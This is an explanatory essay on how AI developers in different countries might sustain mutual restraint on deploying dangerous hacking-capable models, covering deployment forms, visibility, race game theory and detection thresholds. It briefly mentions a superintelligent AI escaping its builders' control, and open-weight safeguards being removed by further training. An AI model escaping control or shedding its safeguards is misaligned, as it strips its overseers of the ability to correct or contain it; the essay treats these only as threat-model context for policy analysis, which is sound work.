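# Mutual restraint among AI developers deploying across borders

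## What is being restrained, and how a model reaches another country

Mutual restraint among AI developers is an arrangement in which companies that train AI models each hold back from deploying a model, or making it available for use, on condition that the others hold back too, even though they could profit from deploying it. Companies in different countries have reason to consider this when a model could do harm wherever it runs and a company that held back alone would risk losing customers to a foreign rival. No single court or regulator has authority over all of them, so each must judge whether the others are complying. This is difficult because a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy and run secretly.

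### Weights, training and inference

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. The resulting file of numbers is called the model's "weights". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

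That file is easy to copy. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a recent model from the Chinese developer Z.ai as having 753 billion numbers. Depending on the format, they take up roughly 0.75 to 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A user sends a question or a task, the chips pass it through the network, and an answer comes out. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the largest models still need powerful hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the largest downloadable models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

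### Four forms of deployment

With hosted access, people use the model over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls, so every prompt and answer passes through those servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can therefore monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke an account or discontinue the model.

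A developer that hosts its model can cut off access quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, announced that the company was removing both models for every customer. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well because it could not check its users' nationality, and that the restriction lasted about three weeks. A hosting developer can read what its users type but may know little about who they are.

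A rival that can get an account on a hosted model can also test it and train its own model on the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this kind of training, called distillation, can spread advanced abilities even when the original weights stay private.

A licensed copy runs on hardware owned by a cloud company or the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns, with one account per developer in each region where Bedrock operates. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they see no logs, prompts or answers. Chinese developers also use this route. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* mentions Z.ai selling through American clouds, including AWS.

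The contract determines how much a developer sees of a licensed copy's use, and contracts change. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) described an arrangement in which customers who used Fable 5 through Bedrock shared their data with Anthropic, which kept it for a time to detect misuse. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that this destroyed Bedrock's value as neutral ground between customers and developers. AWS's *Data retention* page now calls the data-sharing setting legacy and states that AWS passes no customer content to developers. AWS itself stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, under its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy.

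A copy on the customer's own premises can be even harder for the developer to reach. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that runs Gemini models on a customer's hardware, inside sealed software environments, and keeps all data on the local network. Google also offers an air-gapped version of the underlying platform. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* page says this version needs no connection to any outside network. A model on such a machine could not receive a remote command to stop.

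In an open-weight release the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, change and run the model. A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can fix or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the American developer OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot take back. Developers of open-weight models also cannot monitor how people use them, and Tse and colleagues add that a few steps of further training can often remove a model's safeguards. Some public traces remain, such as the 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained versions listed on the *GLM-5.3* page, but Z.ai cannot tell from those figures what any copy is doing.

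Outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than any other kind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had finished testing it by 8 July. CAISI (2026) judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. A foreign government can therefore measure what the model is able to do without knowing who is using it.

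Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, released or not. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure as typical tasks, and finds no standard procedure for reporting on them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use does not produce the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors that a product on sale attracts. Internal use can still affect another country, for instance when an unreleased model finds flaws in software that people run there.

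The table gives the usual position for each form. "Foreign government" means any government other than the developer's own.

| Form | What the developer sees | What a rival developer sees | What a foreign government sees | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Prompts, answers and account details, though often not who is behind an account | The model's behaviour, if it can get an account; published prices and test scores; nothing of other customers' use | What any customer sees, plus whatever its laws or intelligence services obtain | Yes, within hours |
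| Licensed copy abroad | Whatever the contract allows, which may be nothing | The model's behaviour, if the host sells access; otherwise almost nothing | Records it can demand from an operator on its own soil; little elsewhere | Usually, through the host; on an isolated machine, only with the holder's help or a time limit set in advance |
| Open-weight release | Download counts and public derivatives, but not use | The whole model and the same public counts, but not use | The same as a rival developer | No |
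| Internal use | Everything it chooses to record | Announcements and leaks | Announcements and leaks, unless a law, an inspection or intelligence work yields more | Yes, but outsiders cannot confirm it |

An untracked copy is one that runs where neither its developer nor the other party can observe its use. Open release produces untracked copies by design, and theft can produce them from any of the other forms. These copies set the hardest limit on what an agreement can achieve.

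### How mutual restraint differs from other restraint

Developers already hold models back without any agreement. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic acted unilaterally and did not make the restriction depend on what anyone else did.

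A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model more permissive about security work, to vetted users. When rivals behave similarly without any agreement, this is called parallel conduct, and it can hide quite different intentions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to make its tools as widely available as it safely could, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

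Z.ai did something comparable in August, when it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, and then published them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the ongoing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills. But Z.ai had broken no promise to its rivals, and they had no agreed way to respond.

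Regulation binds a company regardless of what its rivals do. Examples include the order to Anthropic in June and the export controls that China proposed in October 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the proposal already requires Chinese companies to register exports of the listed AI technologies in advance and to state the recipient and end use on the form. The Chinese government may therefore learn a good deal about how Chinese models reach other countries, including information that no American company can see.

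Mutual restraint adds a condition: one developer holds back because the other does, and would stop holding back if the other stopped. The restraint can also be narrow, covering only one kind of sale, for example, whereas the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 concerned the pace of AI development as a whole.

Reciprocity gives the condition force. It means answering restraint with restraint, and answering a breach with a response that leaves the breaker worse off. Reciprocity fails if breaches go unnoticed, so it depends on visibility, which is what one party can learn about the other's conduct by any means, from opening an account to reading the newspapers. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is an example of visibility, since anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded the weights and run the same test.

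Verification is more formal, consisting of agreed procedures by which one party checks the other's compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that states may insist on it because a state that limits its own AI while its rival secretly carries on could end up at a strategic disadvantage. They say the checker must confirm both that a party's declared activities are what it says they are and that there are no undeclared ones. Going through a customer list is feasible, for example, but showing that nobody is missing from it is a good deal harder.

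### Developers A and B

In an invented case, Developer A, in the United States, sells hosted access to its models and licenses copies to cloud companies abroad. Developer B, in China, also sells hosted access, and it usually publishes its weights. They are considering a pledge that if a model scores above an agreed level on a test of hacking ability, neither will sell it to unvetted users or publish its weights. To vet a user, the developer checks who the user is and what the work is for. OpenAI says that defenders who pass the check in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme get fewer automatic refusals when they ask for help with security tasks. Under the pledge, both companies could still serve vetted customers, use their strongest models internally and release any model that scores below the agreed level.

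Both halves of the example have real counterparts. Anthropic sells *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations, from $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. The general public can buy the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. If A did the same, whether it was keeping the pledge could depend on whether the test ran with the safeguards on.

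The choice of test matters just as much. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page reports that the company's model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, the same three scored 54.4, 78.0 and 76.5. A threshold of 80 on CyberGym would therefore cover all three models, while one of 60 on ExploitBench would cover only the two American models, and B would presumably be happy to agree to it.

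A would break the pledge mainly for money. Vetting is slow and turns buyers away, and the potential market is large. Anthropic said its suspended models had hundreds of millions of users, while OpenAI planned to vet thousands. A could cheat secretly by approving applicants without proper checks or by letting a cloud partner resell access. The extra sales would be largest while B kept its word, because those customers could not buy from B instead.

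B could cheat in the same way through its own hosted service, but publishing its weights would bring different benefits. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have given up revenue by publishing their weights, but have gained trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition. B would gain these by releasing the strongest hacking model that anyone could download. Everyone would know of the breach at once, but no response from A could undo it, whereas A could end its own improper sales within a day.

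These gains come with a harm to both sides, since hackers who get hold of either model can attack targets in either country. The pledge also has a drawback, because defenders use these models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the guardrails on American models blocked its requests, so it turned to GLM-5.2.

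Before A and B sign an agreement, they need to work out whether each is better off holding back, and how much cheating the threat of retaliation can deter when some breaches go undiscovered. They then have to choose a limit that the other side can observe, and decide how much to show outside evaluators and how to let someone check data centres and chips without exposing secrets. They also need a separate plan for copies that run where nobody can watch. Next, they have to consider each country's law, recruit other developers from rival countries, and set terms for handling a suspected breach and for leaving. They can judge how much restraint the agreement could sustain only after they have done all this.

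## Working out whether each side gains from restraint

Before A and B negotiate, each should work out what the pledge is worth to itself and to the other company by comparing four outcomes: both keep the pledge, only A breaks it, only B breaks it, or both break it. The value of an outcome to one side is called a payoff in game theory, the mathematical study of choices where each side's result depends on what the other does.

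### The same facts can give two different games

Suppose each company's business is worth 10 while both keep the pledge (all the numbers for A and B are invented). If only one company sells its strongest hacking model to any buyer, it gains 5 and the other loses 2 as customers leave. If both sell, they share the new customers and gain 2 each. B can roughly estimate the part of its gain that takes the form of adoption and reputation.

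Hackers then do harm that costs both companies money, through attacks on their systems, lawsuits and new government restrictions. Assume the cost is the same whether one model or two are available, since hackers need only one. If each company puts this cost at 3, the payoffs are:

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| **A breaks the pledge** | A 12, B 5 | A 9, B 9 |

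This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by breaking the pledge whether B keeps it (12 instead of 10) or breaks it (9 instead of 5). B faces the same payoffs, so both break the pledge and get 9 each, although each could have had 10 if both had kept it.

Now suppose each company puts the harm at 6 and nothing else changes:

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 9 |
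| **A breaks the pledge** | A 9, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. A does best by keeping the pledge if B keeps it, and by breaking it if B breaks it. Both keeping the pledge and both breaking it are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither company can gain by changing course alone. The pledge can hold without punishment, but only if each company is confident enough that the other will keep it. With these numbers, A should keep the pledge only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same. If the harm were 9, the threshold would be 50%.

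The customers, models and hackers are the same in both tables. The game changes when the harm exceeds 5, which is what a company earns if it alone cheats. If the harm is below 2, both companies would rather sell freely and have no reason to sign an agreement.

A game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar turning point. Two players who always develop unsafely earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, while two who always develop safely earn 59 each. Safe development becomes the better joint choice only when the chance that an unsafe player loses everything passes about 13%.

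### How much risk makes racing a bad bet

Most of the research concerns governments racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. In the simplest model, mutual restraint is worth 1, winning alone is worth W, and disaster is worth 0. If racing alone ends in disaster with probability p, its average value is (1 − p)W. Racing is better than mutual restraint only when this is greater than 1, which means p must be below 1 − 1/W. That threshold is 50% when W = 2 and 75% when W = 4. On this reasoning, a government that values winning four times as much as mutual restraint should race even at a 70% risk of disaster.

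That assumes a country that races alone and avoids disaster is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, multiply by the chance of winning and count losing as 0 too. They suggest W = 1.5 and a 10% risk of disaster, in which case cheating pays only for a country with a better than 74% chance of winning. But if W is 4, a 28% chance is enough. (They give 1/W as the level of risk above which nobody should race. Their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W.)

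Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 based on their judgement of what states want. They estimate that W would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, and close to 1 if states cared mainly about keeping what they have.

Setting disaster at 0 also builds in a judgement about how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measures both against the outcome where everyone pauses. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma until the risk of disaster reaches 50%, and a trust dilemma above that. If disaster is nine times as bad, the switch comes at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Two officials who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore disagree about which game they are in. One reader objected that leaders might value winning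 very highly for personal reasons, since fast progress could decide whether they die of old age.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

The debate began with Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, which modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked what would lead companies to cooperate on responsible AI development.

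*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma because an arms race depends on each side's capability relative to its rival's. A country that slows down therefore loses ground even if its own AI keeps improving.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries could face either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and acceleration by either one harms both equally. Suppose accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, and finishing first is worth 10 more than finishing second. Accelerating then gains the country 3 on average, before counting the harm. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the harm to each is below 3 and a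 trust dilemma if it is above 3. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone with a good reason to race is already in a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival might attack the project before it is finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's army would also threaten its own country if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overpower that country's institutions. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, and should race only if it expects the other to.

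The paper's example gives a state 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, assuming the table lists the column player's payoff first. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will. This threshold is far below the 80% that A needed because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes in this example.

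Katzke and Futerman also treat domination by a rival as equal to extinction, which can push a state toward building superintelligence rather than holding back. In their example, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not, so it builds one.

A and B cannot rely on this argument, because their pledge concerns commercial models that improve gradually, and Katzke and Futerman themselves expect no decisive advantage from gradual progress. Katzke and Futerman also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

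### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that may not be equally strong. Each either races to superintelligence or pauses. In the mathematics, a country that pauses can still finish first, but its chance is lower. Four variables determine what each should do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead, starting from 0 for equal countries.
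- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser of a race that ends safely gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is how bad a disaster would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how loosely a lead translates into victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a system built by a racing country has a 15% chance of causing a disaster for both countries, and that a system built by a paused country has no chance of causing one.

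If two countries are equal, the winner's advantage is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.2, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68%. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give three situations, depending on the harm from uncontrolled AI. If the harm is below about 0.76, both countries race ("Preemption"). Between 0.76 and 2.16, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

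A fourth situation, Subversion, appears when one country leads. With a capability gap of 0.2, the follower has a 27% chance of winning if both pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 44%. When the harm from uncontrolled AI is set at 1, the follower finds this increase worth the risk. The leader still does better by pausing, because it is more likely than not to win and would add to the danger by racing too. The follower would pause only if it put the harm above about 1.57.

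For A and B, this means that the follower may not pause even if the leader is genuinely willing to hold back. Under the formulas, reducing the winner's advantage could help. If it falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold drops to about 0.80, and the follower pauses at a cost of 1. A leader could try to reduce the advantage by promising to share some of its gains. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could similarly offer a reluctant leader concessions until joining is worthwhile.

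The exact thresholds deserve little confidence. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, and the same number sets how much speed a racing country gains. Lowering it to 5% reduces both the danger of racing and the speed gained, so the point at which equal countries could agree to pause rises only from 0.76 to 1.21. A real shortcut might save a lot of time at little risk, or little time at high risk.

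They also argue that governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures and a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not whether the Chinese or the US government would put the cost at 0.5 or at 3.

### How large the American lead is

The usual way to measure the lead is to find when an American model first matched the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

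The answer depends heavily on which tests are used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied the method to Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives more weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. In *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, Rogelberg (2026) reported on a Stanford study that found the two countries almost level in model performance.

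For A and B, hacking ability is what matters. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites a joint US and British government assessment that put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. Other estimates for Chinese models are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, NDTV reported, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

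Release dates probably understate the lead, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its limited release in April 2026. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's figure.

Anyone considering a pause should also ask how long Chinese developers would need to reach today's best American model. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview about nine months after its release if their recent trends continued. If Chinese models as a whole continued on their trend, matching it would take 11 months.

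The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, instead estimates the US lead from computing power. It estimates that the top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past. The observed lead is shorter, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks narrows the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain more than this by following US developers, since they can also copy proven methods and buy training data after its price has fallen.

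The 6.5-month figure is the weakest of these numbers because it rests on a few experiments. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at the AI company Zyphra, argues that training on another model's answers mostly gives a model its start, and that the large gains come later, when it practises on problems whose answers software can check. It adds that Chinese developers could pay local experts to write the starting material instead, and that they use American models because doing so is cheaper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that learning from leading developers probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

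### Whether a leader can slow only by the length of its lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. By that reasoning, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of up to seven months. This holds only if Chinese developers keep moving at the same speed while the Americans wait.

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, ChinaTalk argues, Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. At first they could keep catching up with models already on sale, but then they would run short of newer ones. American companies would keep improving their models internally, so ChinaTalk predicts that the true gap would hold steady and perhaps widen.

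Limiting development itself would mean giving up more. ChinaTalk expects a cut in American computing power to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If 16 times the computing power gives a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds equally to it, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

Ordinary safety rules cost far less than that. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that proposed American rules would cost 1–2% of a training run. It assumed that America had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. A 2% loss would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times and shorten the lead by three to six days.

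I am convinced that delay slows the follower, but not that it does so by as much as the argument claims. If distillation mainly saves Chinese developers money, they could replace much of it during a long American delay. And if American companies blocked distillation anyway, holding models back would take less away from their rivals.

It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Qian thinks they are reacting to supposed Chinese advantages that matter little over the length of a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but is short of the chips needed to turn it into computing power. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.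 Unless someone specifies in advance how large a lead is enough, a longer lead may become the new minimum.

The pledge between A and B would reduce A's lead only slightly, because it doesn't restrict development or internal use. B might be at an additional disadvantage, since it could no longer distil A's strongest model through an anonymous account, so A should expect B to ask for something in return.

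### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models have two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would make a mutual pause harder to sustain. B has close competitors at home. CFR judged DeepSeek V4 only narrowly ahead of models from Moonshot and Z.ai, and found the gap between Chinese developers much smaller than their gap with the US. If B kept the pledge while a Chinese rival published a similar model, B would lose customers and hackers would still be able to use the rival's model.

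The models also treat a country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, but a company bears only part of the harm it causes. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies can profit from deploying systems nobody has properly checked while the rest of society bears the risk. In the tables above, companies A and B might each put the harm at 3 while their governments put it at 6. The same pledge would then put the companies in a prisoner's dilemma and the governments in a trust dilemma. A government could bring its company's incentives closer to its own by making the company liable for more of the damage. Once the company's expected loss passed 5, it would have no reason to cheat first.

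Finally, each side can only guess at its own payoffs and the other's. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they admit may be false. A can still use rough figures if it writes them as ranges and checks whether the game changes within them. If A thinks the harm to each company lies between 6 and 10, it is in a trust dilemma across that whole range and should concentrate on reassurance. If its range runs from 3 to 8, it cannot tell which game it is in and should plan for a partner who may be tempted to cheat. The prospect of future dealings might hold such a partner to the pledge, depending on how often A would catch a breach.

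## Calculating how much cheating reciprocity can deter

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would cheat if it dealt with the other only once. But A and B would deal with each other every quarter for years, so a company that cheats now also risks what it would have earned from later restraint. Game theorists call this a repeated game and can calculate how often breaches must be detected to make cheating unprofitable.

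### The lowest detection rate that works

The payoffs here are per quarter (again invented, and on a different scale from the earlier tables). Each company earns R = 3 (reward) when both keep the pledge and P = 1 (punishment) when both break it. A company that breaks the pledge while the other keeps it earns T = 5 (temptation).

A payoff next quarter counts for less than the same payoff now, and economists write its weight as δ (delta). At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next quarter is worth 2.7 today. A payoff of x in every quarter from now on is worth x/(1 − δ) in total, so each company gets a total worth 30 if they all keep the pledge for ever and 10 if they all break it.

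Suppose both companies follow a rule called grim trigger: keep the pledge until a breach comes to light, then sell freely for ever. A company thinking of cheating for one quarter can work out the consequences in three steps:

1. It gains T − R = 2 in that quarter.
2. If the other company discovers the breach, it earns 1 instead of 3 in every later quarter, which costs it δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) = 18.
3. If the chance of discovery is d, the expected cost is 18d.

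Cheating does not pay if 18d is at least 2, so d must be at least 11%. In general, restraint holds when

d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)].

The threshold is the same for a company that plans to cheat until someone notices, because it faces the same choice again after each undetected quarter. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for two sellers who collude to keep prices high and only sometimes notice each other's price cuts.

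If T rises to 12, a company gains 9 by cheating and still loses 18 if discovered, so d must be 50%. If T stays at 5 but δ falls to 0.5, the company gains 2 by cheating and loses only 2 if discovered, so the other company must catch every breach immediately.

For untracked copies, d may be close to zero. If B had a 1% chance of discovering a secret copy each quarter, B's threat to end the pledge would deter A only if the copy earned A less than 0.18 extra a quarter.

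At an 11% detection rate, a company that cheated would still have a 62% chance of going a whole year undiscovered. The rate is enough to deter cheating only if A and B have estimated each other's payoffs correctly and both act on those estimates.

### What the weight on the future measures

When δ is 0.9, impatience accounts for a small part of the discount. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a payment loses only about 2.4% of its value by arriving a quarter later, so the rest of the 10% discount must come from the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), which studies how audits can keep paid operators of AI models honest, treats δ as mainly the chance that the relationship survives another round.

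For A and B, a δ of 0.9 implies a chance of about 8% a quarter, or 28% a year, that something other than cheating ends the pledge. A government order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could end it overnight. Political instability therefore weakens reciprocity even if neither company becomes less trustworthy.

The condition must hold for each company separately, and A's restraint depends on B's ability to detect A's breaches. The two companies may differ greatly in how well they can detect each other's breaches. If B publishes its weights, A will know within hours, so d is 100%, but if A lets a cloud partner resell access, B may not find out for years.

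At δ = 0.9, B loses 18 if the pledge ends. Even if cheating is certain to be discovered, the threat of that loss cannot deter B from a release that brings in more than 18 extra, counting all the later benefits of adoption and reputation.

### When discovery is certain but late

An annual audit might be sure to find any breach, but only after the cheat has profited for several quarters. Suppose discovery always comes after L quarters. The cheat earns T for L quarters and P from then on, and restraint holds when

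δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so the pledge can still deter cheating with a delay of six quarters but not seven. An annual audit would be fast enough. If T is 12, the longest workable delay falls to one quarter, and an annual audit would be far too slow.

| Weight on next quarter (δ) | Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Lowest detection rate per quarter | Longest fixed delay |
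|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 11% | 6 quarters |
| 0.9 | 12 | 50% | 1 quarter |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 3 quarters |
| 0.8 | 12 | None is high enough | None is short enough |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 1 quarter |

Unpredictable checks deter cheating better than their average speed suggests. With an 11% chance of detection each quarter, cheating goes undetected for nine quarters on average, yet the pledge still holds. A fixed delay of seven quarters, though shorter, is too long to deter cheating. Random checks work better because they might catch a developer in the first quarter, when it has the most to lose.

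### What false alarms do to an honest agreement

So far, alarms have sounded only when someone cheated. Suppose instead that A's checks on B produce a false alarm in 5% of quarters. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends the pledge. The chance of getting through five years, or 20 quarters, without one is 0.95^20, or 36%, so a pledge that both sides keep has a 64% chance of collapsing in that time. If B's checks on A are equally unreliable, and their errors are independent, the chance of collapse is 87%.

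False alarms also make cheating more tempting. The pledge is now worth 23.8 to each company instead of 30, because it will probably end even if neither company cheats, so a company that cheats has less to lose. The chance that A's alarm sounds when B cheats must now be about 21% to deter B, up from 11%.

*Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1982) offers a solution in its model of a cartel. The firms agree to limit output to keep prices high, but they cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, all the firms produce freely for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

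In this model no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but must still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise a firm could cheat without being punished.

A and B could use the same kind of rule. The table assumes δ = 0.9, T = 5 and a 5% false-alarm rate on A's side. "Punishment" means that both companies sell freely for the stated time and then resume the pledge.

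| Chance of an alarm when B cheats | Shortest punishment that deters B | Share of time honest companies spend in punishment | Value of the pledge to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 21% | Permanent | All of it after the first alarm | 23.8 |
| 30% | 8 quarters | 29% | 25.9 |
| 50% | 4 quarters | 17% | 27.3 |
| 90% | 2 quarters | 9% | 28.4 |

Better detection makes shorter punishments possible, which preserves more of the pledge's value. But temporary punishments work only if both companies stick to steps they can reverse, such as hosted sales. A cartel can raise its prices again when a price war ends, but if B published its strongest weights during a four-quarter punishment, they would still be in circulation in the fifth quarter.

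### When each side sees different evidence

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel all see the same market price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends. Game theorists call this public monitoring. A and B would more likely have private monitoring, where each has evidence the other cannot see. The leading example in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) is secret price cutting, where a firm cannot see a rival's discounts and has to infer them from its own sales.

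This causes confusion even between honest companies. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, at least one of them sees an alarm in almost 10% of quarters, and in 97% of those quarters only one does. If that company retaliates, the other sees an apparently unprovoked breach and may retaliate in turn.

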